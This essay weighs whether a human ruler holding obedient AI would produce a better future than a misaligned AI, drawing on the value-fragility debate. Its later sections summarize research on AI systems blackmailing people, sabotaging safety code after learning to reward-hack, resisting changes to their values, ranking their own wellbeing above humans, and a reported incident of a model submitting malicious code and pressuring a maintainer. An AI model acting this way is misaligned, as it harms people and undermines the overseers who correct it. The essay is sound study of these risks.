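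| Resources | Spent on himself | Spent on others | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 million | about 1 million | almost 0 | about 0% |
| 2 million | about 1 million | about 1 million | 50% |
| 1 billion | about 1 million | about 999 million | 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | about 1 million | nearly 1 trillion | 99.9999% |

So we can't settle the matter by looking at what rich people give now. With 100,000 units, both this man and a man who doesn't care about others at all give nothing. With a trillion, this man gives away almost everything, while the man who doesn't care still gives nothing.

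However, the model does predict how people who already give would respond to having more. Billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what they could spend. If someone with these preferences gave 6 per cent, he would already have all he wanted for himself, and doubling his resources should raise his giving to 53 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill report very little correlation between wealth and the share people give, and say it may even be negative within rich countries. Some donors are surely waiting until they die to give more, but the pattern is still hard to reconcile with the model.

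One explanation is that rich people keep finding new things to want. A commenter on Davidson's post for Forethought points out that 200 years ago people would have laughed at the idea that air conditioning was a necessity. If new technology offered a ruler extra centuries of life or new pleasures, he might need far more than a million units for himself before he spent any on other people.

### What else could absorb the surplus

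The result also depends on how strong the ruler's wishes are relative to each other when he is very rich. Modest resources can nearly satisfy a *satiable* preference, such as a wish for good food. With a *linear* preference, a person values each further unit of resources as much as the last. Logarithmic satisfaction lies between the two, because each unit is worth less than the one before but always worth something. Diminishing returns therefore help other people only if the ruler has some wish to help them. If we remove his small wish to help others, he spends the whole trillion on himself, even though the last unit gives him only a trillionth of a unit of satisfaction.

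That wish may have diminishing returns too. Suppose he gets a thousandth of ln(1 + *y*) in utility from spending *y* units on others. As he gets richer, the share he spends on others levels off at about 0.1 per cent. Such diminishing returns seem quite realistic, since *No Easy Eutopia* notes that what people will pay for a charitable project often depends little on how much good it does. A share of 0.1 per cent would be about 20 million galaxies. On a bounded view, that could be nearly as good as devoting every galaxy to others, but on the total view it loses 99.9 per cent of the value.

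A linear wish for something else would be worse for other people. Suppose the original ruler also likes shrines to himself, and gets two millionths of a unit of satisfaction from each unit he spends on them. He spends about 500,000 units on ordinary pleasures and the rest of his trillion on shrines. Other people get nothing, because in a model like this the ruler spends everything left after his ordinary pleasures on his strongest linear wish. The result would be nearly the same if he preferred shrines to other people's welfare by only 1 per cent.

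Moorhouse and MacAskill give several examples of linear preferences that aren't altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. They guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a hundred were altruistic in the relevant way, about one in ten people with linear preferences would be.

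Some selfish wishes would still fill the universe with happy minds. A ruler who wanted as many blissful copies of himself as possible might create trillions of them. Habryka would count that as a good future, and so would someone who judges a future by its total happiness. Someone who also values variety would value it much less, but even so, the happy copies seem better than trillions of shrines to the ruler with nobody to visit them.

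People also want *positional goods*, which they value because other people have less of them. If there were several rulers, each might want more galaxy-sized works of art than the others, and the contest could use up everything they owned. A sole ruler would already have more than any other person. He might still try to outdo aliens or dead emperors, but he could also satisfy his competitive streak using few resources. A commenter on *We probably won’t just play status games with each other after AGI*, an online essay about life after advanced AI, observes that video games already let people feel like winners by beating computer opponents.

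A ruler might instead hoard the surplus to prolong his own life, as one of Habryka's critics fears. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's post imagines him sending self-replicating probes to convert all reachable matter into stored energy, leaving none for "irrelevant monkeys". This future might contain only one person, but he could live for an extraordinarily long time. A trillion years of his life would contain as much wellbeing as 12.5 billion lives of 80 years if each year were as good as a year of ours, but much less if he grew bored.

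Finally, a ruler might do nothing with the surplus because he had no wishes about it. The result would depend on whether he let other people use it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a bargain in which people with ordinary tastes turn the Milky Way into a utopia, while people who want to maximise total wellbeing take all the other galaxies. Both groups get nearly everything they want. A ruler who already owned everything would not need to bargain, but he would lose almost nothing by agreeing to such a split if somebody asked.

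A self-interested ruler might refuse to let people settle distant parts of the universe because they could become rivals. But obedient AI could travel with them and enforce his rules, so refusing would make sense only if he was extremely cautious or didn't want to think about it. An indifferent ruler could therefore leave behind either a vast population or an empty universe, and the outcome might depend on whether he granted a single request to settle it.

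### How much people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would need for their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would then have made someone the richest person in the world. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Depending on the country, between 8 and 39 per cent of people wanted as much as they could get.

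This suggests that a randomly chosen ruler would probably have modest material wishes. But people with unlimited wants tended to value power and success more, so they are probably overrepresented among those who would try to seize the world. We also can't tell from the answers what respondents wanted the money for, or whether they valued every extra dollar equally. Someone who got only a little pleasure from the last billion would pick the highest figure, and so would someone who planned to give it all away.

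Economists objected that earlier research had already shown that wants are insatiable. They cited Richard Easterlin's work on American surveys from 1975 to 1991, which asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants rise with income, so the gap between what people have and what they want never closes. Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed the full data on 11,865 people in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants, a substantial share had none, and only about half of all respondents said they wanted a lot of money.

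The surveys covered only ten consumer goods, and nothing on the scale of a galaxy. The results are good evidence that many people can have enough of the things they know about. They don't show what people would do once they had enough, and someone content with a house and a car may have no particular wish to create a billion happy strangers.

### Descendants and subjects

If a ruler wanted many children, he would have a selfish reason to create many people. Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, kept hundreds of concubines, and popular accounts credit him with at least 888 children. But large harems are weak evidence that kings wanted children for their own sake, because before reliable contraception, a king who only wanted sex with hundreds of women would still have had many children.

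Most modern billionaires have families of ordinary size. Bill Gates has three children and Jeff Bezos has four, though either could pay surrogates to bear hundreds. But Elon Musk, who often warns about falling birth rates, has at least 14, and Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, said in 2024 that he had more than 100 through sperm donation. Dictators also vary. Hitler had no known children, and Pol Pot had one daughter.

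Even a thousand children would need only a tiny part of one planet. Their number would matter less than what the ruler let them do afterwards. If 1,000 descendants doubled every 50 years, they would number about a trillion after 1,500 years. But a ruler who expected to live forever might see ambitious descendants as a threat. Moulay Ismail's sons fought over his throne for about thirty years after he died, and a ruler who knew such stories might keep his family small.

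Rulers have often wanted more subjects too, usually because they needed workers and soldiers. In 1966, Ceaușescu banned most abortions in Romania to increase the population, and births almost doubled the next year. He did much less to give the children good lives. By the time he fell, more than 100,000 were living in state institutions, many of them cold, hungry and neglected. China's leaders thought their economy needed fewer births, and from about 1980 they limited most couples to one child.

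A ruler with obedient AI would have no economic reason to demand more births or to prevent them, so he might leave the decision to parents. He might also stop thinking about how many subjects he has, which would be fine for people who already had land and resources but not for people who needed his permission to expand.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether self-interest could produce a very good future even if nobody aimed at one. Selfish people have made the world much richer because they prosper by selling others what they want. But this depends on people needing each other's business, and a ruler with obedient AI would not need anyone's. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that selfish people may have no reason to create good lives that don't benefit them, and may create poor lives, such as those of digital servants, if doing so benefits them.

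### Company made to order

A ruler might keep at least some humans alive for company. One commenter on Davidson's post for Forethought thinks that even a vile ruler would need other people, and guesses that simulated love or fear wouldn't satisfy him. Another replies that a silicon mind is no less real than one made of flesh. This commenter argues that developers could train an AI to be funnier, braver, friendlier or more attractive than any human, so a dictator who didn't care about people would have every reason to replace them. The first commenter admits that some people already seem attached to chatbots, but thinks that most would choose humans because they need human affection so deeply.

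*We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* makes a fuller case for AI friends. It asks readers to imagine discovering that their closest friend has always been a robot, and predicts that most people would be confused but would still care about the friend. That seems plausible, but it shows only that affection can survive such a discovery. People who would keep a friend they learned was a robot might still prefer humans when making new friends.

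One reader of the essay objects that AI friends would be too pliable and would have no lives of their own. Training them to seem independent wouldn't help, because they would only be acting that way to please their owner. This is a good objection for most of us, but it is weaker for a ruler, because his human friends would know he could have them killed and so would also have strong reasons to flatter him. If he could tolerate that, he could probably tolerate flattery from AIs too.

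Replacing people with AIs would be a catastrophe for the people, but whether it made the future less valuable would depend partly on what the AIs were like. In *The stakes of AI moral status*, Carlsmith uses the term *moral patients* for beings that matter in themselves, and that we therefore shouldn't use however we please. If the ruler's AI companions felt nothing, he would be alone without knowing it, but if they were conscious and had good lives, his court could be as happy as a human one.

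A ruler could also design companions who were conscious but existed only to serve him. Another reader of the essay on status games asks whether creating a conscious being whose deepest wish is to date you would be a form of slavery. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy their servitude. People who judge a life only by how it feels could count these servants as flourishing, but those who value freedom might not. The servants would not warn us if something was wrong, because their designer would have made them satisfied.

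Most people keep up with at most a few hundred friends, so a ruler's companions alone would not fill many galaxies, but workers might. A ruler who wanted shrines on every planet would need an immense number of AI systems to build them, and if these were conscious, they would make up almost the entire population of the future. *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that some digital beings might exist just long enough to finish one task before being shut down. On a *critical-level* view, which counts a life as good only if its wellbeing passes some threshold, a huge number of these short lives could make the future worse even if they were happy.

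Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* raises the possibility that AI systems will run small programs similar enough to the pain mechanisms in our brains that they suffer. It warns that owners may use these programs widely anyway if they are profitable, and puts the chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent. That figure leaves out happiness, so the future could still be good overall even if suffering increases. Habryka's argument that purpose-built minds mostly wouldn't suffer also applies to these programs.

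If pain made the workers slightly more efficient, a ruler with a little sympathy for them could give up that efficiency and hardly notice. But he would first have to ask his AI whether the workers could suffer, and he might never think to do so.

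## Whether small differences between human values become large ones

A ruler might fill billions of galaxies with people and still waste nearly all of those galaxies because of one gap in his idea of a good life. Suppose he wanted everyone to be happy but saw nothing wrong with repetition. He might have his AI work out the happiest hour a person can have and give everyone that hour repeatedly, forever. The hour could include love, music and jokes, but after the first time through, nothing new would ever happen to anyone.

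In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI with this gap and argues that a future can lose almost all its worth if the mind in charge lacks just one essential human value. In another of his examples, a mind that cared about feelings but not their causes might feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend without having done either. In a third, a mind that cared about discoveries but not experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks several such omissions would be ruinous, but not all, and a ruler who merely disliked one kind of music would presumably do limited damage.

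Yudkowsky expects most powerful minds to lack our kind of boredom. Any efficient mind would explore for a while, but most would then repeat the best option they had found. People want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution, and a human ruler would almost certainly want it too. But *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists sympathy, along with boredom and consciousness, as a quality whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. A callous ruler has little sympathy, so by Yudkowsky's standard a future under human rule could also lose most of its value.

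### How great power separates similar goals

Differences like these do little harm today because nobody can rearrange the world completely. One ruler might care only about how much pleasure there is, and another only about how much anyone discovers or creates. The table gives invented scores for five things they might do.

| Option | Pleasure | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people in a famine | 1 | 1 |
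| Build schools and clinics | 6 | 5 |
| Make everyone rich and well educated | 9 | 8 |
| Fill the galaxy with minds designed only for bliss | 1,000 | 0 |
| Fill the galaxy with unfeeling machines that make discoveries | 0 | 1,000 |

While only the first three options are possible, the two rulers agree about everything and might believe they have the same values. Once obedient AI makes the last two possible, each ruler picks a future that the other considers worthless.

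*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), part of the *Better Futures* series, describes a real disagreement of this kind about wellbeing. Some philosophers think wellbeing consists of good experiences, others think it consists of getting what one wants, and others add goods such as knowledge and friendship. These philosophers mostly agree about how to help people now, because money, health and education usually improve a life on all these accounts. But they would disagree sharply about how to design new beings.

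Scott Alexander makes a similar point about whole moral systems in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). Utilitarians (who want as much total wellbeing as possible), religious believers and people who think morality means following rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander jokes that if each group took its morality to extremes, utilitarians would cover the universe with rats on heroin, believers would sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and rule-followers would all become libertarians. He compares the three systems to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a track through the middle of the map and then run to opposite ends of it.

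How badly goals diverge depends on whether they stay correlated at the extremes. Alexander begins with a mild case, in which the person with the strongest grip seldom has the strongest arms. If grip and arm strength follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, the person with the strongest grip out of a million would score about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean for grip and, on average, about 4.4 for arm strength. If human values were this closely related, one person's ideal world would be nearly ideal for everyone else. But Alexander doubts that moral systems are like this, because a believer would find a universe of drugged nervous tissue abominable, not merely second best.

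The argument for fragility needs two goals to diverge so sharply that the world that scores highest on one is, on average, no better by the other than a world picked at random. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that this would happen if the goals were correlated among familiar options but not among the vastly larger set available to a superintelligence. He adds that defenders of the argument need to say much more about when and why the correlation would disappear.

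### Carlsmith's question about other people

Yudkowsky was worried about AI, but nothing in this reasoning applies only to machines. Carlsmith therefore asks why a person with slightly different values wouldn't produce a worthless future, if an AI with slightly wrong values would.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content for people to live in experience machines, which provide perfect experiences of things that aren't really happening. Some don't mind endless repetition. If they still held these views after long reflection, they would be about as bad as a paperclip maximizer by Yudkowsky's standard.

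People can also agree about nearly everything and still want opposite futures. Classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Carlsmith notes that they think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians for an empty one. Classical utilitarians might also disagree about which state of mind is the most blissful, and each faction would think the others were wasting the galaxies' resources.

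His example of egoists is closer to most historical rulers. If Bob wants pleasure and status for Bob, and Sally wants the same things for Sally, their wishes are identical apart from the name, but Bob's ideal future might contain nothing for Sally. People whose wishes differ only slightly can therefore differ completely in whom they care about.

Carlsmith agrees that humans have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, but he says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to keep their values close. The agreement that anthropologists find across cultures doesn't resolve this, because it concerns everyday conduct such as helping relatives and sharing food, where different values still agree, like the train lines in Alexander's analogy before they separate. Soares expects an AI's mind to be a tangle of improvised parts, with final goals that depend on how it resolves its contradictions,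 and Carlsmith thinks this describes people rather well too. Reflection might lead most people to similar values, but Carlsmith regards that as a convenient hypothesis that needs evidence.

Carlsmith rejects the argument's most extreme conclusion, that none of us could trust anyone else with the future, or even ourselves, since reading a book or falling in love might change our values slightly. He thinks "tons of humans" would do far better than paperclips, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live. He doesn't defend this estimate at length, but it fits ordinary experience. Most of us can think of someone whose idea of paradise differs from ours but who would create a world we would be glad to live in.

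Carlsmith also thinks much of the danger comes from letting anyone optimise the whole universe without opposition. People have never had identical values, and have lived together partly because laws, rivals and elections stopped anyone from getting everything they wanted. A human ruler with obedient AI would escape these limits just as a misaligned AI would.

### Adding values or multiplying them

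The loss from a gap in the ruler's values depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are five parts (happiness, freedom, friendship, knowledge and variety), each scored from 0 to 1. If their contributions add up, the value of the future is the average of the five scores. If each part matters only in combination with the others, the value is closer to the product of the scores.

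| How much of each element the future has | If values add | If values multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all five | 50% | 3% |
| Nine-tenths of all five | 90% | 59% |
| All of four and half of one | 90% | 50% |
| All of four and none of one | 80% | 0% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value is often better modelled as the product of factors such as happiness, variety and freedom. Their examples of worlds missing one factor are a world of happy, free clones, which lacks variety, and a world of happy, varied drones, which lacks freedom. They compare these worlds to the life of someone who has good relationships and plenty of money but is severely depressed, which may be much closer to an average life than to the best ones.

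They also calculate the value of the future when five independent scores are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is still 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 3 per cent of the maximum. About half of these futures don't reach 1 per cent, a quarter reach 3.4 per cent, and only one in a thousand gets above 48 per cent.

A human ruler's scores wouldn't be random, though, and the shared core could raise them. Suppose it guaranteed at least half of each element, with each score equally likely to fall anywhere between a half and 1. The average future would then be worth about 24 per cent of the maximum, but the worst would be worth only 3 per cent, because five halves multiplied together make one thirty-second. An AI that had learned nine-tenths of every element would do much better than the average human ruler. A ruler who gave his subjects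 no freedom at all would score zero, so in this model a human would not necessarily do better than an AI.

Multiplying all the elements together seems too harsh. It gives a world of happy, loving people who know very little the same score as a lifeless universe, and hardly anyone would agree with that. Consciousness is the best candidate for a true multiplier, since without it no one is there to benefit from anything else. A human ruler would be conscious, but the AI companions and workers he created might not be. The other elements probably combine in a way that falls between adding and multiplying, so that losing one would greatly reduce the total value without eliminating it.

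The ruler could also help by letting different communities live in different ways. Each might make its own mistakes, but the good in each would add to the total, so one community's blind spot would no longer spoil the whole future. Even if the average community did no better than the ruler would have done, the result would be much less risky.

### Why the differences might stay small

A ruler might never push any of his values to an extreme. Alexander writes that his own moral sense tries to follow all of his values at once, so the extreme outcome of any one of them repels him. Someone with similarly mixed feelings might stop at a rich and pleasant world that most people would enjoy. But if he carelessly ordered an obedient AI to make everyone as happy as possible, it might pursue that value to an extreme for him, unless it understood that he meant something milder.

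The long reflection that Habryka assumes could weaken this protection by removing the contradictions that keep a ruler from taking one value to an extreme. A hedonist with muddled views might fill the world with parties, art and friendship, but after making those views fully consistent, might replace all of it with whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy.

The variety of human wants gives a better reason for optimism. Suppose one ruler gives pleasure a weight of 60 per cent and knowledge 40 per cent, while another does the reverse. If both goods have diminishing returns, each ruler will spend something on both. We can model how the first ruler values a future as *p*^0.6 × *k*^0.4, where *p* and *k* are the shares of resources that go to pleasure and knowledge, and swap the exponents for the second. Each would then rate the other's ideal future at 92 per cent of his own. If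 the returns never diminished, each would spend everything on his favourite and the rating would fall to 67 per cent, still far above what he would give a future devoted to paperclips. The rating falls to about 1 per cent only if the weights are as lopsided as 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, with or without diminishing returns.

Ordinary differences in emphasis needn't be disastrous. The danger comes from a ruler who gives almost no weight to something important, as an egoist does with other people's happiness. Another danger is that a few experiences could be far better than all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If an experience's value depended on its intensity, a ruler who filled the universe with the second-best kind could lose at least half the possible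 value. Carlsmith asks those who rely on human wants being satiable whether an AI could be given satiable wants too. If it could, their argument would also make a future ruled by that AI look better.

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, doubts the premise of this argument. The usual examples of flawed values leave out an entire element of value, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learned about faces from many examples would make mistakes, but it would usually draw something very like a face. Grace expects values learned from examples to be imperfect in the same way. Even a mind that kept these values forever might create a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one imaginable. One commenter objects that a powerful optimiser would search for flaws in whatever it had learned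 and exploit them.

Grace's comparison supports the case for a human ruler, because most people's values differ more like two faces than like a face and a face without a nose. A person with almost no sympathy may be an exception. Her other argument gives that case little support. She points out that the world is already full of people and companies whose aims conflict with the common good, and that laws and social pressure keep correcting them. She thinks the important question is whether we can correct AIs faster than their influence grows, but a ruler whom nobody can remove is already too powerful to be corrected this way.

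Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), offers a different reason to trust some people with power. He notes that a strict utilitarian with enough power would, like the paperclip maximizer ("Clippy"), want to kill everyone, because their atoms could support more pleasure in some other form. Most people wouldn't do this, and he thinks this is partly because they give some weight to what others want, even when they don't want it themselves. A ruler who is nice in this way might consider his subjects' hobbies a waste of matter and still leave his subjects alone. His idea of the good could then be badly wrong without ruining everyone else's life.

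### Far better than nothing, and far below the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people's moral outlooks imply we are living through a catastrophe, yet few of these people would say that an empty planet would be better. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists see species disappearing, and socialists see extreme inequality.

The same could be true of a human ruler's future. If we could have had 20 billion perfect galaxies, then on the total view a future worth 3 per cent of that would be as good as about 600 million of them. That would be enormously better than nothing, though losing the rest would be one of the greatest losses imaginable. So showing that a ruler would waste 97 per cent of the possible value doesn't show that his future would be worthless.

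Anyone who argues that shared human nature sets a floor on the value of a future ruled by a few people has to apply the same standard to humans and AIs. If they think an AI with nearly human values would ruin everything because value is fragile, they need to explain why a human with nearly our values wouldn't. They could reply that a flawed utopia is still wonderful, but that reply would also cover an AI whose utopia has flaws of the same size.

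Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group of people who spend all their money on making paperclips. A liberal society would tolerate them, as it tolerates stamp collectors. We would object if they killed their neighbours to get more wire, and killing for resources is a large part of what people fear from a misaligned AI. But this tolerance works because everyone else has a home and money of their own. A human who took the whole world and left other people nothing would have no better claim to it than an AI that did the same.

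An AI may well be much more likely than a person to lack something essential, such as sympathy or any interest in whether anyone is conscious, which would still be a reason to treat human and AI values differently. Whether this is so depends on what AIs actually learn to value. We can't establish it just by pointing out that their values would differ from ours, because other people's values do too.

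## Whether a misaligned AI trained on human data would share the core

A good con artist understands kindness and can act kindly without being motivated by it. He can tell which small favours will make a lonely widow trust him, and he may do them every day for a year, but he stops once he has her savings.

People who ask whether an AI "has human values" may be asking whether it understands human concepts, whether it behaves as a decent person would, or whether its motives would lead it to act on those values even if nobody could interfere. Once an AI had taken control, only its motives would matter much, because it would no longer need to please anyone. The claim that a misaligned AI would lack the shared core is about motives, but nearly all the evidence is about concepts and behaviour.

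### What each stage of training rewards

Today's leading AIs, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are *language models*, which first learn to predict text. Developers give the model an enormous amount of human writing and adjust it whenever it predicts the next word badly. Having some internal model of jealousy helps the AI predict what a jealous husband in a novel will say, so this stage (*pretraining*) gives it a detailed grasp of human concepts. Pretraining doesn't give the AI a reason to side with the husband or the wife, since it teaches the AI to continue a murderer's diary as well as a saint's.

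Developers then train the model towards a particular character by describing how an assistant should behave and having people or other AIs reward answers that fit the description. This directly shapes behaviour, but its effect on motives is less certain. An AI that cares about honesty and an AI that cares about looking honest can give the same answers and earn the same rewards.

Models also practise tasks such as repairing software, and an automatic check rewards them if they succeed. This method, *reinforcement learning*, makes the behaviour that earned the reward more likely. Davidson's essay for Forethought lists drives that such training might produce, including a wish to make progress minute by minute and an aversion to doing anything the task doesn't require. He expects the mix of drives to vary by industry. An AI counsellor might get a lot of training in kindness, while an AI that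 runs a factory might get very little. If an AI took over, its former job could therefore affect what it did with the world.

### Shared concepts

Davidson doubts that AIs will have alien goals, because he thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that humans and AIs both learn. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They checked whether a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text treated the same things as similar. Better language models matched the picture models more closely. But the scores reached only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was mostly noise.

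Researchers can also look inside a model. Many neurons, the small units that make up these systems, seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and a famous one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames much of this on design flaws in early models. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of one image model, but with ordinary design improvements the share rose to between 99 and 100 per cent. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons even in the largest models.

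A neuron may do things that its label leaves out. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay says that researchers have tried replacing part of a model with a component that does only what they describe, and that these replacements don't work. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith adds that researchers are more likely to report the concepts they recognise.

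He nevertheless thinks shared concepts make shared motives more likely. Evolution could not make early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. An AI already has a concept of honesty when developers start training it to be honest, so the training can attach a motive to that concept. This is a good reason to expect more overlap with human motives than a random mind would have, though the con artist understood honesty and still had no motive to be honest.

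An AI's concepts can also match ours in ordinary cases but differ in strange ones. An image classifier may label photographs reliably and still misclassify pictures altered in ways that would fool no human. Carlsmith thinks we can tolerate this in an AI that follows instructions, because it needs to behave safely only in the situations it actually meets. An AI that ruled the world could create any situation it liked, and Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong goals could then destroy nearly everything of value. His reassurance is about preventing a takeover, so we can't infer much from it about the world after one.

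### What models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They swapped the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like a preference. They then gave each outcome an average score μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the model's answers. The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

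P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If *x* scores one point more than *y* and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked them open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same human writing.

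People would reject some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, which is encouraging, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed. A human ruler might well also oppose having their values changed and put their own wellbeing above other people's.

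The exchange rates may look more extreme than the preferences behind them. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves in which every tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount to the score. Suppose each tenfold increase adds 0.46 points and all the spreads are 1. A model that chose one Japanese life over one American life only 63 per cent of the time would then have an exchange rate of ten to one. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for "no preference".

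Models from different companies still differ, too. Anthropic's *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* used more than 300,000 questions about conflicts between values and found distinct priorities in each model tested, so developers' choices evidently still matter. But both studies relied on models' answers to questions, and an AI's answers about hypothetical people may be a poor guide to how it would treat real people.

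### Villains learned from human writing

Human writing contains plenty of cruelty, and models can pick it up from little training. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant putting security holes in code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, recommending harmful acts or claiming that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did this on the same questions.

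In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not start behaving maliciously. So the model in the earlier version seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly write such code.

Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence of this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified an internal pattern that was most active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

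Rewards for completing tasks can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

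These results fit the theory in Anthropic's *The persona selection model* that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training selects and refines one of them. If this is right, a misaligned AI might resemble a villain from a novel more than a paperclip maximizer. It would then share more of our psychology, including some of the worst parts, than the standard examples of misaligned AI suggest.

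### How far good character carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude not to act like a villainous AI. They used fictional office dilemmas in which the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one, the AI reads emails revealing that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Older Claude models had learned good behaviour mostly from ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore treated these unfamiliar situations as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as they expected an AI in such a story to behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

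The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. A *token* is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI discussing its ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |
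| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's principles | 19% |

In the advice used for training, a human faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it, whereas in the tests the AI faced the dilemma itself. Because the training was so different from the tests, the result is better evidence of a general change than success after practising on similar dilemmas would be. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

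Kutasov and colleagues found that these gains survived later reinforcement learning, but they used tasks aimed at making the model harmless. Long training that rewards only results would be a much harder test. They also found that a model could give different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what it believed itself. It had learned what Claude was supposed to think without fully adopting those views.

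An incident in July 2026 showed that an AI can know an action is harmful and still take it. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

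The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public version would not normally behave this way. But removing the safeguards doesn't explain why learning that the victim was real made no difference. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which might be an improvement, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

Anthropic has used Kutasov's methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably received training of this kind. Lindsey, writing from inside the company in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's results suggest that some methods generalize better than others, but even the good ones give us little reason to assume that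 an AI trained to be a kind assistant would still be kind if it ruled.

### Goals that training gets wrong

An AI can also learn a goal that its makers never considered. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ran past it to the end. It had kept its skill at the game but learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

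A critic of Davidson in the LessWrong discussion mentions a similar case, in which a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. In such simple cases, people can usually work out what the AI learned and describe it in ordinary words. The critic suspects that this will get harder as AIs become more complex, but admits knowing of no strong evidence.

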